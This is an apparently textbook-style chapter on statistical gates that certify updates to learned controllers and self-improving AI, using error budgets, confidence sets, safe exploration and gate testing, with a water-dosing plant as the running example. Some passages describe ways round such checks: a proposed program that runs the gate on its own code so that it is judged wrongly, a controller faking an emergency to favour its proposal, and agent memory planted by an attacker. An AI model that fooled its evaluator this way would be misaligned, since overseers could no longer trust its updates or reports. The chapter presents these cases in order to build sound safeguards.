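Each test has its own chance of error. Suppose a controller makes 100 harmful proposals, and each has a 5% chance of passing an independent test. The gate has a 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, chance of rejecting them all, and so a 99.4% chance of accepting at least one. Fourteen such proposals are enough to make a harmful acceptance more likely than not. This is the worst case, where each proposal is only slightly harmful, because seriously harmful proposals pass less than 5% of the time.

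Testing proposals on the data that the controller used to find them is even more dangerous, because the controller may have picked up on chance features of those data. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) avoids this by splitting the data. Its algorithm uses records of earlier policies to estimate how a new one would perform, giving more weight to the runs that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. It uses a fifth of the runs to search for one candidate and the rest to test that candidate once. The candidate passes if a lower confidence bound on its performance reaches a level set by the user. If it fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

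During the search, the algorithm predicts whether each policy would pass the later test and prefers those it predicts will pass. With few runs, these predictions can be too optimistic, so the chosen candidate fails the test. That wastes an opportunity but doesn't raise the risk of accepting a bad policy.

The test can be very cautious. Thomas and colleagues simulated 95% lower bounds on skewed data like those their weighting produces. A bound that assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution never failed in 100,000 trials at any sample size, although a 5% failure rate was acceptable. A bootstrap bound, which resamples the data to estimate their variability, was much less cautious and failed about 5% of the time, but it has no strict guarantee.

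Dividing the data protects only one test. Thomas and colleagues also describe a version that repeats the procedure as new data arrive. They originally bounded the chance of accepting any bad policy over k rounds at 2δ, where δ is the error rate of one round. Thomas (2017) corrected this bound to kδ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. At δ = 5%, the corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds, so it no longer guarantees anything.

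An evaluator can test several candidates on the same held-back data if it fixes the list before it sees the outcomes. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Audit-First VAPO*, use this to choose a rule for admitting training updates to a language model when the program that marks the model's answers makes mistakes. They record what every rule on the list would do and only then reveal the correct marks. For each rule they bound three quantities, one of which compares the rate of harmful updates with a chosen limit. If the list has m rules and there are n cases, all the bounds hold together with probability 1 − δ when each has a margin of

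√(log(3m/δ) / 2n).

With 1,000 cases and δ = 5%, the margin is 0.045 for one rule and 0.066 for 100 rules, an increase of less than half. If no rule meets the limits, the system admits no updates. Hu and colleagues report that the certificate held in 57 of 60 runs with different kinds of marking error.

### Spending a fixed error budget

When nobody knows how many proposals there will be, the evaluator can give the kth test an error rate α_k and choose the rates so that their sum never exceeds a total budget δ. The chance of any harmful acceptance is at most the sum of the separate chances, so it stays within δ however many tests there are. One such choice is

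α_k = δ / [k(k + 1)].

Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the terms cancel in pairs and the infinite sum is exactly δ.

The tests get much stricter for later proposals. The table assumes a total budget of 5% and a fresh set of dosing trials for each proposal, with a standard error of 0.2. The last column shows how often the gate would accept a = 1 if the true θ were 0.8, in which case the change would bring a gain of 0.3.

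| Attempt | Error rate allowed | Standard errors above zero required | Chance of accepting the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 1.96 | 32% |
| 2 | 0.83% | 2.39 | 19% |
| 10 | 0.045% | 3.32 | 3% |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 4.42 | 0.2% |

The hundredth proposal would need about seven times as many trials as the first to have the same 32% chance.

Alqithami (2026), in *DC-Ada*, gives a formula that turns an error rate into a number of trials. The method adjusts how robots in a team interpret their sensors. It tries a random adjustment and keeps it if the team's total reward, or return, rises by more than a margin τ. If returns always lie between −R and R, and the average gain comes from S independent paired runs, the probability of accepting an adjustment that doesn't help is at most

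exp(−Sτ² / 8R²).

With R = 1, a margin of 0.5 and 100 paired runs, the bound is exp(−3.125), or 4.4%. With a margin of 0.1, bringing the bound down to 5% takes 2,397 paired runs, and reducing it a hundredfold, to 0.05%, takes 6,081. A stricter error rate therefore requires far fewer extra runs than a smaller margin.

In the main experiments, Alqithami used a single paired run and a margin of zero, which makes the bound 100%. The method also tried eight adjustments and kept the best, so even with better settings the bound would have to be multiplied by eight. A bound of 4.4% for each adjustment would become 35%. The trial runs lasted only a quarter of a full episode, and an adjustment that helps early may do harm later.

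A budget across proposals doesn't cover repeated checks of the same proposal. If a change has exactly zero benefit and the operators keep running trials, recomputing an ordinary 95% bound after each one, the bound will eventually show a gain. The e-values described earlier avoid this problem, and so does a confidence sequence. It gives a set after each trial, and with 95% probability every one of these sets contains θ. The gate can therefore use the latest set at any time and for any number of proposals. For normally distributed noise, a standard confidence sequence extends at least about 3.0 standard errors either side of the estimate, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary 95% interval. At that minimum width, the dosing interval would run from 0.39 to 1.61, and the gate would accept increases only below about 0.79.

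### The Statistical Gödel Machine

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) combines fresh data, an error budget and a protected evaluator. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is useful. Such proofs are rarely available for systems that learn from noisy data, so Wu and colleagues use a five-step procedure that accepts statistical evidence instead.

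1. The proposer generates candidates and may screen them on development data.
2. The evaluator freezes one candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule and the test.
3. It reserves an error rate α_k for this attempt before seeing any of the test data.
4. It scores the candidate and the incumbent on the same new examples, and installs the candidate only if the test succeeds.
5. It records the attempt and never refunds the error rate, even after a failure or an interruption.

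The proposer can't modify the scoring, the test data, the test or the record of the budget. A change to any of these needs its own justification, because the old certificates don't cover it.

For each example, let X be the candidate's score minus the incumbent's, which lies between −1 and 1. The evaluator keeps an e-value, the running score described earlier, and multiplies it by 1 + λX after each example, where λ is a fraction chosen in advance. It accepts the candidate if the e-value reaches 1/α_k. At the tenth attempt, with a total budget of 5%, the e-value must reach 2,200.

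Wu and colleagues prove that the probability of ever installing a change that isn't an improvement is at most δ, provided that each test is valid given everything that happened before it and the tests' error rates sum to no more than δ. The attempts don't have to be independent. If the scoring rule and the distribution of examples also stay the same, then with probability at least 1 − δ the system never gets worse. The proof doesn't ensure that the system will find or accept any improvements.

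Their first experiment used a standard method of numerical integration on 36 functions. Each proposal changed the number of intervals, and performance was the share of functions integrated to within 0.001. They ran 2,000 sequences of 40 proposals under each acceptance rule.

| Acceptance rule | Sequences with a change that was not an improvement | Functions solved at the end | Paired evaluations per sequence |
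|---|---|---|---|
| Positive average on eight examples | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Separate 5% test for each proposal | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Error budget of 5% in total | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |

Confirmation on fresh examples clearly helped, but it took about nine times the resources. Adding the budget did not improve on the separate 5% tests. When Wu and colleagues tightened the tolerance to 0.0001, even the eight-example rule made no mistakes, and all three rules reached the same final performance.

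The second experiment used artificial proposals, some helpful, some harmful and some with no effect. The budget reduced the share of sequences with a mistaken acceptance from 3.35–3.95% to 0.15–0.20%. Nearly all the mistakes it prevented were acceptances of changes with no effect. Even without the budget, at most one sequence in 2,000 had a harmful change accepted. The budget also blocked many improvements. When the largest available gain was 0.10, it allowed an average of 0.32 improvements per sequence, compared with 1.30 for separate tests.

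Part of this loss came from the choice of λ. Each example gave a result of +1 or −1, and λ was 0.2, so each result multiplied the score by 1.2 or 0.8. With a gain of 0.10, 55% of the results are positive and the logarithm of the score falls very slightly on average, so the test accepts such a gain mostly by luck. At the tenth attempt it accepted the gain 4.6% of the time, but no test with the same error rate and limit of 512 examples could have accepted it more than 14.6% of the time.

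Wu and colleagues also trained an image classifier and let the procedure propose new learning rates. On 25,000 randomly drawn test images, the first candidate was right on 3,941 that the incumbent got wrong and wrong on 954 that the incumbent got right, so the evaluator installed it. On separate images, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 77.4%. The second candidate had gained 0.43 percentage points on the development data, but on the test images it corrected 401 of the incumbent's errors and made 405 new ones, so the evaluator refused it. Each confirmation took about half a minute of computing, compared with about four hours for all the training. Two attempts are too few to estimate how often the procedure makes mistakes, though they show that it can run.

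Over a very long series of proposals, shrinking error rates can stop progress. Wu and colleagues prove that the number of acceptances is finite if the evidence in each attempt has a fixed limit, such as at most 512 results of +1 or −1. Their bound on that number is far too large to predict when acceptances would stop. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* builds on their procedure and adds a correction for how editing a software agent changes the tasks on which it is later judged. Wu and colleagues note that the combined method has not been proved safe.

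### Proposals that can run the gate

A proposed dose is only a number, but a proposed software update is a program and may contain a copy of the gate. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a program is good if it outputs 1 on a certain input and bad otherwise, and the incumbent outputs 0. The proposed program runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate would accept it and 1 if the gate would reject it.

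By a standard theorem of computer science, anyone with the gate's code can write a program that is no better than the incumbent if the gate accepts it and better if the gate rejects it. So no gate that always reaches a decision can both accept every improvement and reject everything else.

Randomizing the gate doesn't help. If a randomized gate were wrong at most a third of the time on every proposal, a computer could check every possible sequence of coin tosses and take the more likely answer. That would give a gate that is never wrong, which the theorem rules out. Hiding the gate's code makes it harder to write a program that the gate judges wrongly, but such a program still exists. The theorem does not apply to a gate that relies on human judgement, because that gate isn't a computer program.

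The theorem does not rule out a gate that is required only to avoid harmful changes, since a gate that rejects everything meets that requirement. Schmidhuber's proof-based machine is also such a gate. Moser and colleagues show that any such machine must miss infinitely many real improvements.

The conflict disappears if the evaluator sets a time limit for programs to answer. Suppose a program counts as good only if it outputs 1 within T steps, and the gate runs each candidate on a finite list for up to T steps. The gate then takes longer than T steps in total, so a candidate that runs the whole gate inside itself can't finish in time, and the gate correctly rejects it as bad. Within these limits, the gate can find an improvement whenever the list contains one, and it never accepts anything else.

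This guarantee covers only the score with the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that raises this score while true performance falls. With ten tasks, the first program solves all of them, but too slowly to count, so its score is 0. Each update makes the program fast on one task and wrong on another. After five updates the score is 5, but the program solves only five tasks. The gate accepts all five updates because the lost answers always came after the time limit. Moser and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the evaluation from time to time with a longer limit, so that slow answers count too.

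## What to do after a refusal

A refusal keeps the current controller in use, but a different version of the update may still bring the improvement. Operators should first try changing the proposed update, which needs no new data, and then collect more evidence if that fails. They should replace the acceptance rule only as a last resort, because doing so gives up the guarantee that an accepted update helps.

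### Taking a smaller step

At the waterworks, the gate refused an increase of 1.5 because it would do harm if the parameter were at the bottom of the interval. An increase of 1 passes. The evaluator can report the limit of 1.216 when it refuses, and the second attempt does not add to the risk of error because it is tested against the same confidence set.

Shrinking the step works when the proposal goes in the right direction but too far. Suppose a second plant, on another river, estimates θ at 0.2 with an interval from −0.2 to 0.6. Every increase in dose does harm if θ is −0.2, and every decrease does harm if θ is 0.6, so no change of any size helps at every value. A smaller step can pass if a small enough change in the proposed direction helps at every value in the set, even if the benefit of the full step changes sign, as it does for the increase of 1.5 when θ is 0.75.

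A smaller step can also fail because of fixed costs. If any change of dose at the first plant cost an extra 0.2 in staff time, no increase would pass, because the largest worst-case benefit there is only 0.185.

### Changing only the well-tested parts

A controller acts in many different conditions, and the records may cover some of them well and others hardly at all. A partial update follows the proposal where evidence is ample and copies the incumbent everywhere else. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, turn this idea into an algorithm, known as SPIBB, for systems with a finite number of states:

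1. Count how often each action occurs in each state in the records.
2. Mark every combination of state and action that occurs fewer than N times.
3. Keep the incumbent's probability for every marked action.
4. In each state, give the remaining probability to the unmarked action with the highest estimated value.
5. Re-estimate the values under the new policy, and repeat from step 4 until the policy stops changing.

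The table shows one round of this for a single state, using their numbers.

| Action | Estimated value | Incumbent's probability | Enough data? | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | no | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | yes | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | yes | 0.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.2 | no | 0.2 |

The average estimated value rises from 2.6 to 3.0. Action 4 has the highest estimated value, but the records contain too few examples of it to trust that estimate, so its probability stays at 0.2. A method that relied only on the estimates would always choose action 4.

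The proof treats the rarely tried actions as part of the environment that both policies face. For this to work, the records must come from running the incumbent. With probability 1 − δ, the new policy's true return is then at most ζ below the incumbent's, where

ζ = [4V/(1 − γ)] × √[(2/N) log(2SA·2^S/δ)] − (estimated gain).

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, V is the largest possible return and γ is the discount factor. The theorem guarantees an improvement only if the estimated gain exceeds the error term.

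That error term can be very large. The main test used a simulated grid of 25 squares with four actions and a discount factor of 0.95. With N = 20 and 95% confidence, the error term is about 128, although no return on the grid can exceed 1. The incumbent's return was 0.4 and the best possible was 0.6. Reducing the error term to that difference of 0.2 would take about 8 million observations of every action that the algorithm may change. The formula is therefore too loose to be useful for these tests, and a strict gate would still have to check the partial update with a tighter bound.

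The experimental results are much better than the formula implies. Laroche and colleagues repeated the grid test 100,000 times and averaged performance over the worst 1% of repetitions. SPIBB did at least as well as the incumbent by this measure, apart from small shortfalls when the threshold was low and the data came from only ten runs. Optimizing for the estimated model improved on the incumbent on average but fairly often produced disastrous policies. This happened even with large datasets, because the incumbent took some actions so rarely that they appeared in the data only once or twice.

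On randomly generated systems with 50 states, SPIBB was too cautious when the incumbent was poor and data were scarce. When the incumbent was already close to optimal, only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1% of runs. A neural-network version flew a simulated helicopter, replacing exact counts with a measure of how many similar situations the data contained. Ordinary training produced a controller that flew worse on average than the incumbent. SPIBB improved average performance, and with a threshold of 8 or more it also improved the average over the worst 10% of runs.

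A plant whose staff set the dose by judgement has no written incumbent to copy. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) estimates the incumbent from how often people took each action in each state. This adds to ζ an allowance that halves when the number of recorded runs quadruples. In the paper's tests, using the estimated incumbent reduced performance only slightly.

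Simão and colleagues also test a softer version that combines partial updates with smaller steps. It multiplies the size of each change in an action's probability by the uncertainty about that action, and caps the sum of these products in each state. With a cap of 0.1, the update can move a probability of up to 0.5 between two actions that each have an uncertainty of 0.1, but only 0.1 if one of them has an uncertainty of 0.9.

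These methods treat a large number of records as good evidence. If staff raised the dose for reasons they never wrote down, a combination with thousands of records can still be misleading, and a partial update would change the controller for that combination.

### Making the action depend on a measurement

Sometimes no single action works because the set includes conditions that need different actions. Suppose θ at the second plant turns out to be 0.6 in warm water and −0.2 in cold water. No fixed change in dose would pass, but a conditional update would pass if it raised the dose by 0.6 when the water is warm, for a gain of 0.18, and left the dose unchanged when it is cold.

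The measurement must be available before the plant acts and must distinguish the values reliably. If the plant classifies a cold day as warm, the higher dose loses 0.30. The update still helps on average if fewer than 37.5% of the days the plant classifies as warm are cold, so the evaluator needs an upper bound on that share.

The operators also need to choose the measurement before seeing the results that will justify it, because trying many measurements carries the same risk as testing many proposals. They then need a confidence set for each of the two kinds of day, and the two sets must jointly have the promised coverage.

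### Collecting more evidence

If θ at the second plant doesn't vary with anything the operators can measure, they need to narrow the interval. It now extends 0.4 on either side of the estimate, 0.2, so no increase can pass until the half-width falls below 0.2. If the estimate stays at 0.2, that takes a little over four times the current amount of data, and even then the gate accepts only tiny increases. Certifying an increase of 0.2, the best choice if θ really is 0.2, takes more than 16 times the current amount.

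The estimate will usually change as more data arrive. If the true θ is 0.2, quadrupling the data gives only about a 50% chance that any increase will pass. Raising that chance to 80% takes about eight times the original amount of data. The operators should fix the number of trials in advance or use a confidence sequence.

A drift allowance makes the requirement much steeper.

| Drift allowance | Total data needed before any increase passes |
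|---|---|
| 0 | more than 4 times |
| 0.1 | more than 16 times |
| 0.15 | more than 64 times |
| 0.2 or more | no amount is enough |

More data of the same kind can't help if the interval is wide because the parameter isn't identified. The operators then need a different experiment, such as one that varies something the incumbent always holds constant.

Experiments cause losses of their own. Suppose the operators alternate between raising and lowering the dose by z. The effects of θ cancel on average, so the average loss per trial is z²/2. The information from each trial is also proportional to z², so halving z cuts the loss per trial to a quarter but requires four times as many trials. The total loss in reaching a given precision is therefore the same for any z.

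### When evidence has to come before the risk

If experiments use up a safety margin that never recovers, the controller may be unable to learn enough. Saligrama (2026), in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, studies controllers that must stay safe under every model not yet ruled out. *Commitment* is the first action that leaves no safe way to continue if a rival model is true. The controller needs evidence against that rival before it takes the action, because the action's result comes too late to justify it.

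One example is a device that may be healthy or worn. In each round the controller picks a command u between 0 and 1 and earns a reward of u. If the device is worn, the command also uses up u² of its thermal headroom, the amount of heating it can still tolerate. The only sign of wear is a noisy reading whose average is u for a worn device and zero for a healthy one.

Suppose the headroom is 2, the noise has variance 1 and there are 1,000 rounds. Until the controller has ruled out wear, the squares of its commands can total at most 2. Commands of equal size in every round would then earn about 45 in total, while a controller that knew the device was healthy would earn 1,000.

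The same limit restricts what the controller can learn. Saligrama measures evidence by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how well data distinguish two explanations. The commands allowed before commitment can produce at most 1 unit of it, however long the controller waits. Using full power reliably on a healthy device, while wrongly exceeding a worn device's budget at most once in a million runs, takes about 13.8 units. The exact form of the bound implies that a controller meeting this one-in-a-million requirement can exceed the worn device's budget in at most about 9.5% of runs on a healthy device. On average it gives up at least 860 of the possible 1,000.

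If the device regains even 0.1 of headroom per round, the available evidence can reach 13.8 units after about 256 rounds. A gauge that reads the remaining headroom directly can also help. One small test then leaves a lasting difference between a healthy device and a worn one, and the controller can keep reading the gauge without further risk. An operator stuck at this point should therefore consider a new instrument before a riskier experiment.

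Saligrama also gives conditions under which a controller can learn safely and approach the best possible performance. The parameter must stay fixed, and each cautious experiment must be safe and return the system to a state from which the next one can start. The experiments must be informative, rewards must be bounded, and the performance lost to caution must shrink as the estimate improves.

A vehicle braking before a wall meets these conditions. Its braking strength is unknown, so it approaches at a speed that would be safe at the lower confidence limit for that strength, brakes fully and measures its deceleration. Each stop is safe and provides new evidence, and a reset puts the vehicle back at the start. As the limit rises, the vehicle can approach faster, and its average shortfall from the best safe speed tends to zero. If it used its best estimate instead of the lower limit, it would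 hit the wall about half the time, and more data would make the overshoot smaller but no less frequent.

At the waterworks, safe trials would have to leave the plant unchanged. If sludge from a high dose stays in the tanks after the dose returns to normal, each trial reduces a margin that may not recover.

### Exploring with a way back

The gatekeeper method decides during operation whether an experiment is worth running. Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, use it for a robot that must reach a goal while learning about its own dynamics. The planner first computes a backup path that is safe under every parameter value in the set and every allowed disturbance. It then generates detours of various lengths that would reveal more about the parameters and then rejoin the backup path.

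For each detour, the planner computes a tube containing every position the robot could reach under any parameter value in the set. It rejects the detour if the tube leaves the safe region, or if the cost so far, the extra cost of the detour and the cost of finishing on the backup path add up to more than a fixed budget. Among the remaining detours, it picks the one that should shrink the set most, with a penalty for length. If none remains, the robot follows the backup path. After each segment, the planner updates the set and computes a new backup path.

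The safety proof assumes that disturbances have a known limit, that the robot observes its full state and that the initial set contains the true parameters. The robot must also stay inside the planned tube. To guarantee the budget, the first backup path must fit within it, and shrinking the parameter set must never make the backup use more of the budget.

Naveed and colleagues tested the method on two simulated quadrotors with unknown air drag, with cost capped at 110% of the original cautious plan's. With one unknown drag coefficient, exploration shrank the coefficient's range by 88%, and the flight's cost was 82.5% of the cautious plan's. With two unknown coefficients, the ranges shrank by 34% and 88.8%, and the cost was 81.3% of the cautious plan's. The planner rejected many detours in the second test because the quadrotor was flying through a narrow corridor.

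In both tests, the gains from the experiments exceeded the losses from running them, but the method guarantees only that the experiments stay within the budget. In Saligrama's device without recovery, the planner could remain safe, but it would run out of experiments the budget allows before it could rule out wear.

### Using a different decision rule

When the operators can't narrow the set any further, they may decide that refusing every change gives up too much potential improvement. They then need a rule that allows some risk of harm. The table compares four choices at the second plant, where θ lies between −0.2 and 0.6. Regret is how much worse a choice performs than the best dose for the true θ, and here it equals (θ − a)²/2.

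| Rule | Change in dose | Benefit if θ = −0.2 | Benefit if θ = 0.6 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the incumbent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Minimax regret | 0.2 | −0.06 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Expected benefit, average θ of 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.025 | 0.055 | 0.125 |
| Largest increase within a loss budget of 0.02 | 0.083 | −0.02 | 0.046 | 0.134 |

Minimax regret picks the action whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the midpoint of the interval. Its main attractions are that it counts missed gains as losses and doesn't require assumptions about which values of θ are likely.

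Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, apply this rule to a policy maker who chooses what share of a population to move from the status quo to a new policy. Imagine a company with many similar plants and one fixed update, whose benefit per plant is somewhere between −0.2 and 0.6. When the benefit grows in proportion to the share, the rule for an interval from l to u that contains zero is

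share = u/(u − l),

which is 0.75 here. If the update is good, the quarter of plants left out miss 0.6 each. If it is bad, the other three quarters lose 0.2 each. Either way, the average regret is 0.15. The single plant chooses a much smaller change because its costs grow with the square of the dose change.

This formula assumes that the ends of the interval are known. When the company has to estimate them, sampling error can lead the rule to update more plants. Suppose the true benefit lies within 0.4 of a quantity that the company estimates at 0.2. With a standard error of 0.1, one optimal rule still updates about 75% of the plants. With a standard error of 0.3 it updates 97%, and above about 0.32 it updates all of them. The gradual rollout guards against making the same mistake everywhere, and works like adding artificial noise to the estimate before deciding. The noisier the estimate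 already is, the less noise the rule adds. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that this simple model approximates a large class of decisions in which sampling error and lack of identification both matter. When data are abundant, they recommend putting estimates of u and l into the formula above.

Minimax regret has serious drawbacks for a gate. A more optimistic upper limit makes the rule take more risk, even when the evidence of harm is the same. If the interval ran from −0.2 to 1.0, the rule would raise the dose by 0.4 instead of 0.2, and the possible loss would grow from 0.06 to 0.16. The rule's choice can also depend on options it would not select. If the pump couldn't raise the dose by more than 0.3, the rule would choose an increase of about 0.14, although 0.2 would still be available.

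Maximizing expected benefit requires a prior, a statement of how likely each value of θ is. With the dosing formula, the best change equals the average θ under the prior. This rule uses what the engineers know, and they can also use it to decide whether another experiment is worth running. But if θ isn't identified, data may never correct a bad prior. An engineer who puts an 80% probability on −0.2 and 20% on 0.6 would lower the dose by 0.04, while one who thinks both equally likely would raise it by 0.2. More records of the same kind might not resolve their disagreement.

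They could agree on a range of priors instead. If every prior in the range puts the average θ between 0.05 and 0.35, any increase below 0.1 has a positive expected benefit under all of them. The gate is the extreme case in which the range includes every possible prior on the set.

A loss budget keeps more of the gate's protection. It allows a change if the worst-case loss stays within a stated amount, so the plant's operators know how much harm they have accepted. Someone still has to choose that amount and decide which of the permitted changes is best. The evaluator also has to keep a running total of the losses, since ten changes that each lose 0.02 lose 0.2 in total.

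A budget for total violations can also allow experiments that the strict rule would block. Saligrama's impossibility result holds when the probability of any violation must be small under every model, and it does not generally apply to such a budget. Saligrama notes that earlier work in a related setting showed that this kind of budget can allow the exploration needed for nearly optimal learning.

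All these rules can accept harmful changes even when the confidence set contains the true θ. The evaluator should therefore record each use of such a rule as an exception to the gate, and the learned controller must not choose the rule, the prior or the budget.

### When keeping the incumbent does harm

So far, we have counted refusing a change as zero benefit, but that is relative to keeping the incumbent. If the incumbent's performance is declining, the plant's performance will decline too after a refusal. The evaluator therefore has to compare both controllers over the period in which they would run. Suppose the incumbent scored 8 last month but would score 5 next month, and a proposed controller would score 6. An evaluator who used last month's score would see a loss of 2 and reject the proposal, even though it would score 1 point higher than the incumbent next month.

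A correct comparison can still leave the plant with a failing controller. The table shows invented scores for a plant whose current dosing rule no longer works for the river.

| | Score at first value of θ | Score at second value of θ |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | −2 | −6 |
| Proposal | −3 | −2 |
| Shutdown, with water from a neighbouring plant | −1 | −1 |

The gate refuses the proposal because it would score 1 less than the incumbent at the first value. If the proposal and the incumbent are the only options, the plant keeps the incumbent, which may score −6. Shutdown beats the incumbent at both values, by 1 and by 5, so the gate would accept it as a proposal. The evaluator should always include a safe shutdown and a human takeover in the comparison, whether or not the learned controller suggests them.

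Shutting down or switching to manual control isn't automatically safe. Cutting off a town's water can do more harm than a poor dose, and an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. Staff who haven't set the dose by hand for years may do it worse than the failing controller. The evaluator needs information about how both alternatives would perform at each value of θ, as it does for any other proposal.

The comparison also has a deadline. If the tanks become unsafe in ten hours and a takeover needs four, the evaluator has six hours to decide. Waiting longer for better evidence would leave too little time for the takeover. The evidence that the incumbent is failing must come from outside the learned controller, which could otherwise report a false emergency to make its proposal look better.

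A controller may be able to act on partial knowledge when time runs out. In another of Saligrama's examples, a fault pushes one of eight components towards its safety limit, and the controller can inspect one component per round for 36 rounds. At the deadline it protects every component it hasn't ruled out and divides its output by the number it protects. In simulation, an average of 3.62 components remained. The controller earned an average of 0.39 per round over 1,000 rounds, compared with 0.16 for protecting all eight and 1 for knowing the faulty component from the start. The chance of wrongly ruling out the faulty component was at most one in a million.

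## Testing the gate before and during use

A gate can fail by accepting harmful updates or by refusing so many updates that it is useless. In simulation, the designer chooses the true θ and can count both kinds of failure. In a running plant, nobody knows θ or can observe what a refused update would have done. Most of the testing therefore has to happen before the gate goes into use.

### What to measure

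The guarantee depends on coverage, so the designer should check coverage separately by choosing a θ, simulating the trials, building the set and recording whether it contains that θ. If coverage is 95%, about 9,460 to 9,540 of the sets from 10,000 repetitions should contain it.

The next step is to count both harmful acceptances and missed improvements, because a gate that refuses every update has no harmful acceptances. Suppose a company considers the increase a = 1 at 1,000 simulated plants. At half of them θ is 0.4 and the increase loses 0.1, while at the other half θ is 0.8 and it gains 0.3. The table shows the expected results when each plant runs its own trials with a standard error of 0.2.

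| Rule | Harmful changes accepted | Improvements accepted | Improvements missed | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never change | 0 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| Accept on average benefit | 154 | 467 | 33 | 125 |
| Gate | 3.5 | 161 | 339 | 48 |

The gate prevents nearly all the harm, but the average rule gains more than twice as much. The gate would gain more than the average rule only if each harmful change lost more than about 0.61, which is twice what a good change gains. Published tests don't always report harm separately from average gain. Petrik and colleagues reported average returns, whereas the tests of the Statistical Gödel Machine counted mistaken acceptances separately.

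The number of accepted improvements doesn't show how large they are, so the designer should also record the certified gain, which is the worst-case benefit at acceptance. At the plants where θ is 0.8, the accepted changes have an average certified gain of 0.13 and a true gain of 0.3. Their average estimated gain is higher than both, at 0.52, because the gate accepts changes where the estimate happens to be high. A company that added up the estimates would report far more benefit than it received.

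The last measure is how long a change runs without a valid certificate. If θ may drift by 0.05 per day, the certificate for an increase of 1 lasts about 2.2 days with the original trial results. A plant that repeats the trials every 30 days and gets the same results would have no valid certificate 93% of the time, or 73% of the time for an increase of 0.4. The records should also show which dose the plant used during those gaps, because keeping the new dose risks harm and returning to the old one gives up the gain.

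Counting the certificates issued would not reveal this problem, because the robot that Trakas and colleagues tested could hold certificates that it could not use under current conditions. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) limits the time without a certificate for linear systems with unknown dynamics, in which a learned controller runs only while a certification condition holds and a fallback runs otherwise. The number of fallback steps grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of the running time. If the power were 2, the limit on fallback steps would be about four times as high for a run of a million steps as for a run of a thousand.

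### Harm among accepted changes

The 5% bound limits harmful acceptances as a share of all proposals, not of the accepted ones. If a controller makes 1,000 proposals, the bound allows an average of 50 harmful acceptances. If the gate accepts only 100 proposals, up to half of them could be harmful. In general,

harmful share of accepted proposals ≤ error bound / acceptance rate.

The share of accepted changes that do harm depends on how good the proposals are. If the change helps at only 20 of the company's 1,000 plants, and θ is 0.4 at the other 980, the gate accepts about seven harmful changes and six helpful ones. The gate is well within its guarantee, because fewer than 1% of all proposals lead to a harmful acceptance, but more than half of the changes it accepts do harm.

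A stricter gate accepts fewer harmful changes but misses more helpful ones. If the company requires the estimate to be 2.58 standard errors above the break-even point instead of 1.96, it accepts about one harmful change and three helpful ones. The harmful share of accepted changes falls from 51% to 27%, but the company misses 17 of the 20 improvements instead of 14.

The same distinction matters in *SafeCommit*, where the confidence set is a list of possible worlds that an AI agent can't rule out. Suppose someone asks the agent to delete temporary files, and its memory lists a folder as disposable. In one possible world that is still true, and in another the folder now holds shared results. The agent can't delete anything while both worlds remain, but it can run a probe, which is a check with few side effects, such as looking up who owns the folder.

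The method scores each world by how badly it fits the evidence and uses conformal calibration to decide which worlds to keep. Each simulated episode had three to six worlds and three possible actions. The agent's memory could be out of date, contradictory or planted by an attacker, or its permissions could have changed. Each of ten runs used 2,000 episodes to calibrate the set of kept worlds at 95% coverage and 4,000 others to test it. In the table, the last column is the third divided by the second.

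| Method | Episodes in which it acted | Unsafe actions, share of all episodes | Unsafe actions, share of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the best-supported world | 100% | 41.2% | 41.2% |
| Act unless the leading worlds score closely | 67.3% | 19.2% | 28.5% |
| Probe one world at random, then act | 100% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Certificate, no probes | 47.2% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| Certificate, up to two probes | 100% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

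Without probes, the 5% guarantee held because the agent acted in fewer than half of the episodes, but 5.3% of the actions it took were unsafe. With probes, it completed 97.4% of the tasks instead of 44.7%, with almost no change in unsafe actions per episode. It needed an average of 0.55 probes per episode. Every probe in the simulation gave a correct answer, but real checks may not.

### Simulating known parameter values

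The value of θ used in a test can make a gate look much safer than it is. With a = 1, the gate accepts a harmful change in only about four trials out of 100,000 when θ is 0.1. The rate peaks at 2.5% just below θ = 0.5, where the change is barely harmful. A test has to include values just below 0.5 to show whether the gate meets its limit.

The designer should also hold the set fixed and simulate the benefit at its edges. At the bottom of the original interval, the simulation should reproduce the evaluator's figure of 0.108. A simulated benefit below the evaluator's bound anywhere in the set means the bound is wrong. If the benefit is above the bound everywhere, the bound is valid but loose, and the gate is rejecting changes it could accept.

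Random draws rarely reach the edges when there are several parameters. *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers* (2026) describes a test of a learned controller on 28 simulated systems, with each physical parameter drawn from within 10% of its normal value. For each system, the largest excess in 200 runs set the limit, and 1,000 new runs measured how often the controller exceeded it. The results put the rate of one kind of failure, the state leaving its required region, at no more than 1.1% with 95% confidence. Like the earlier bounds from sampled conditions, this one covers only new draws from the same distribution, so a gate meant to guarantee safety at every value also needs tests deliberately placed at the edges.

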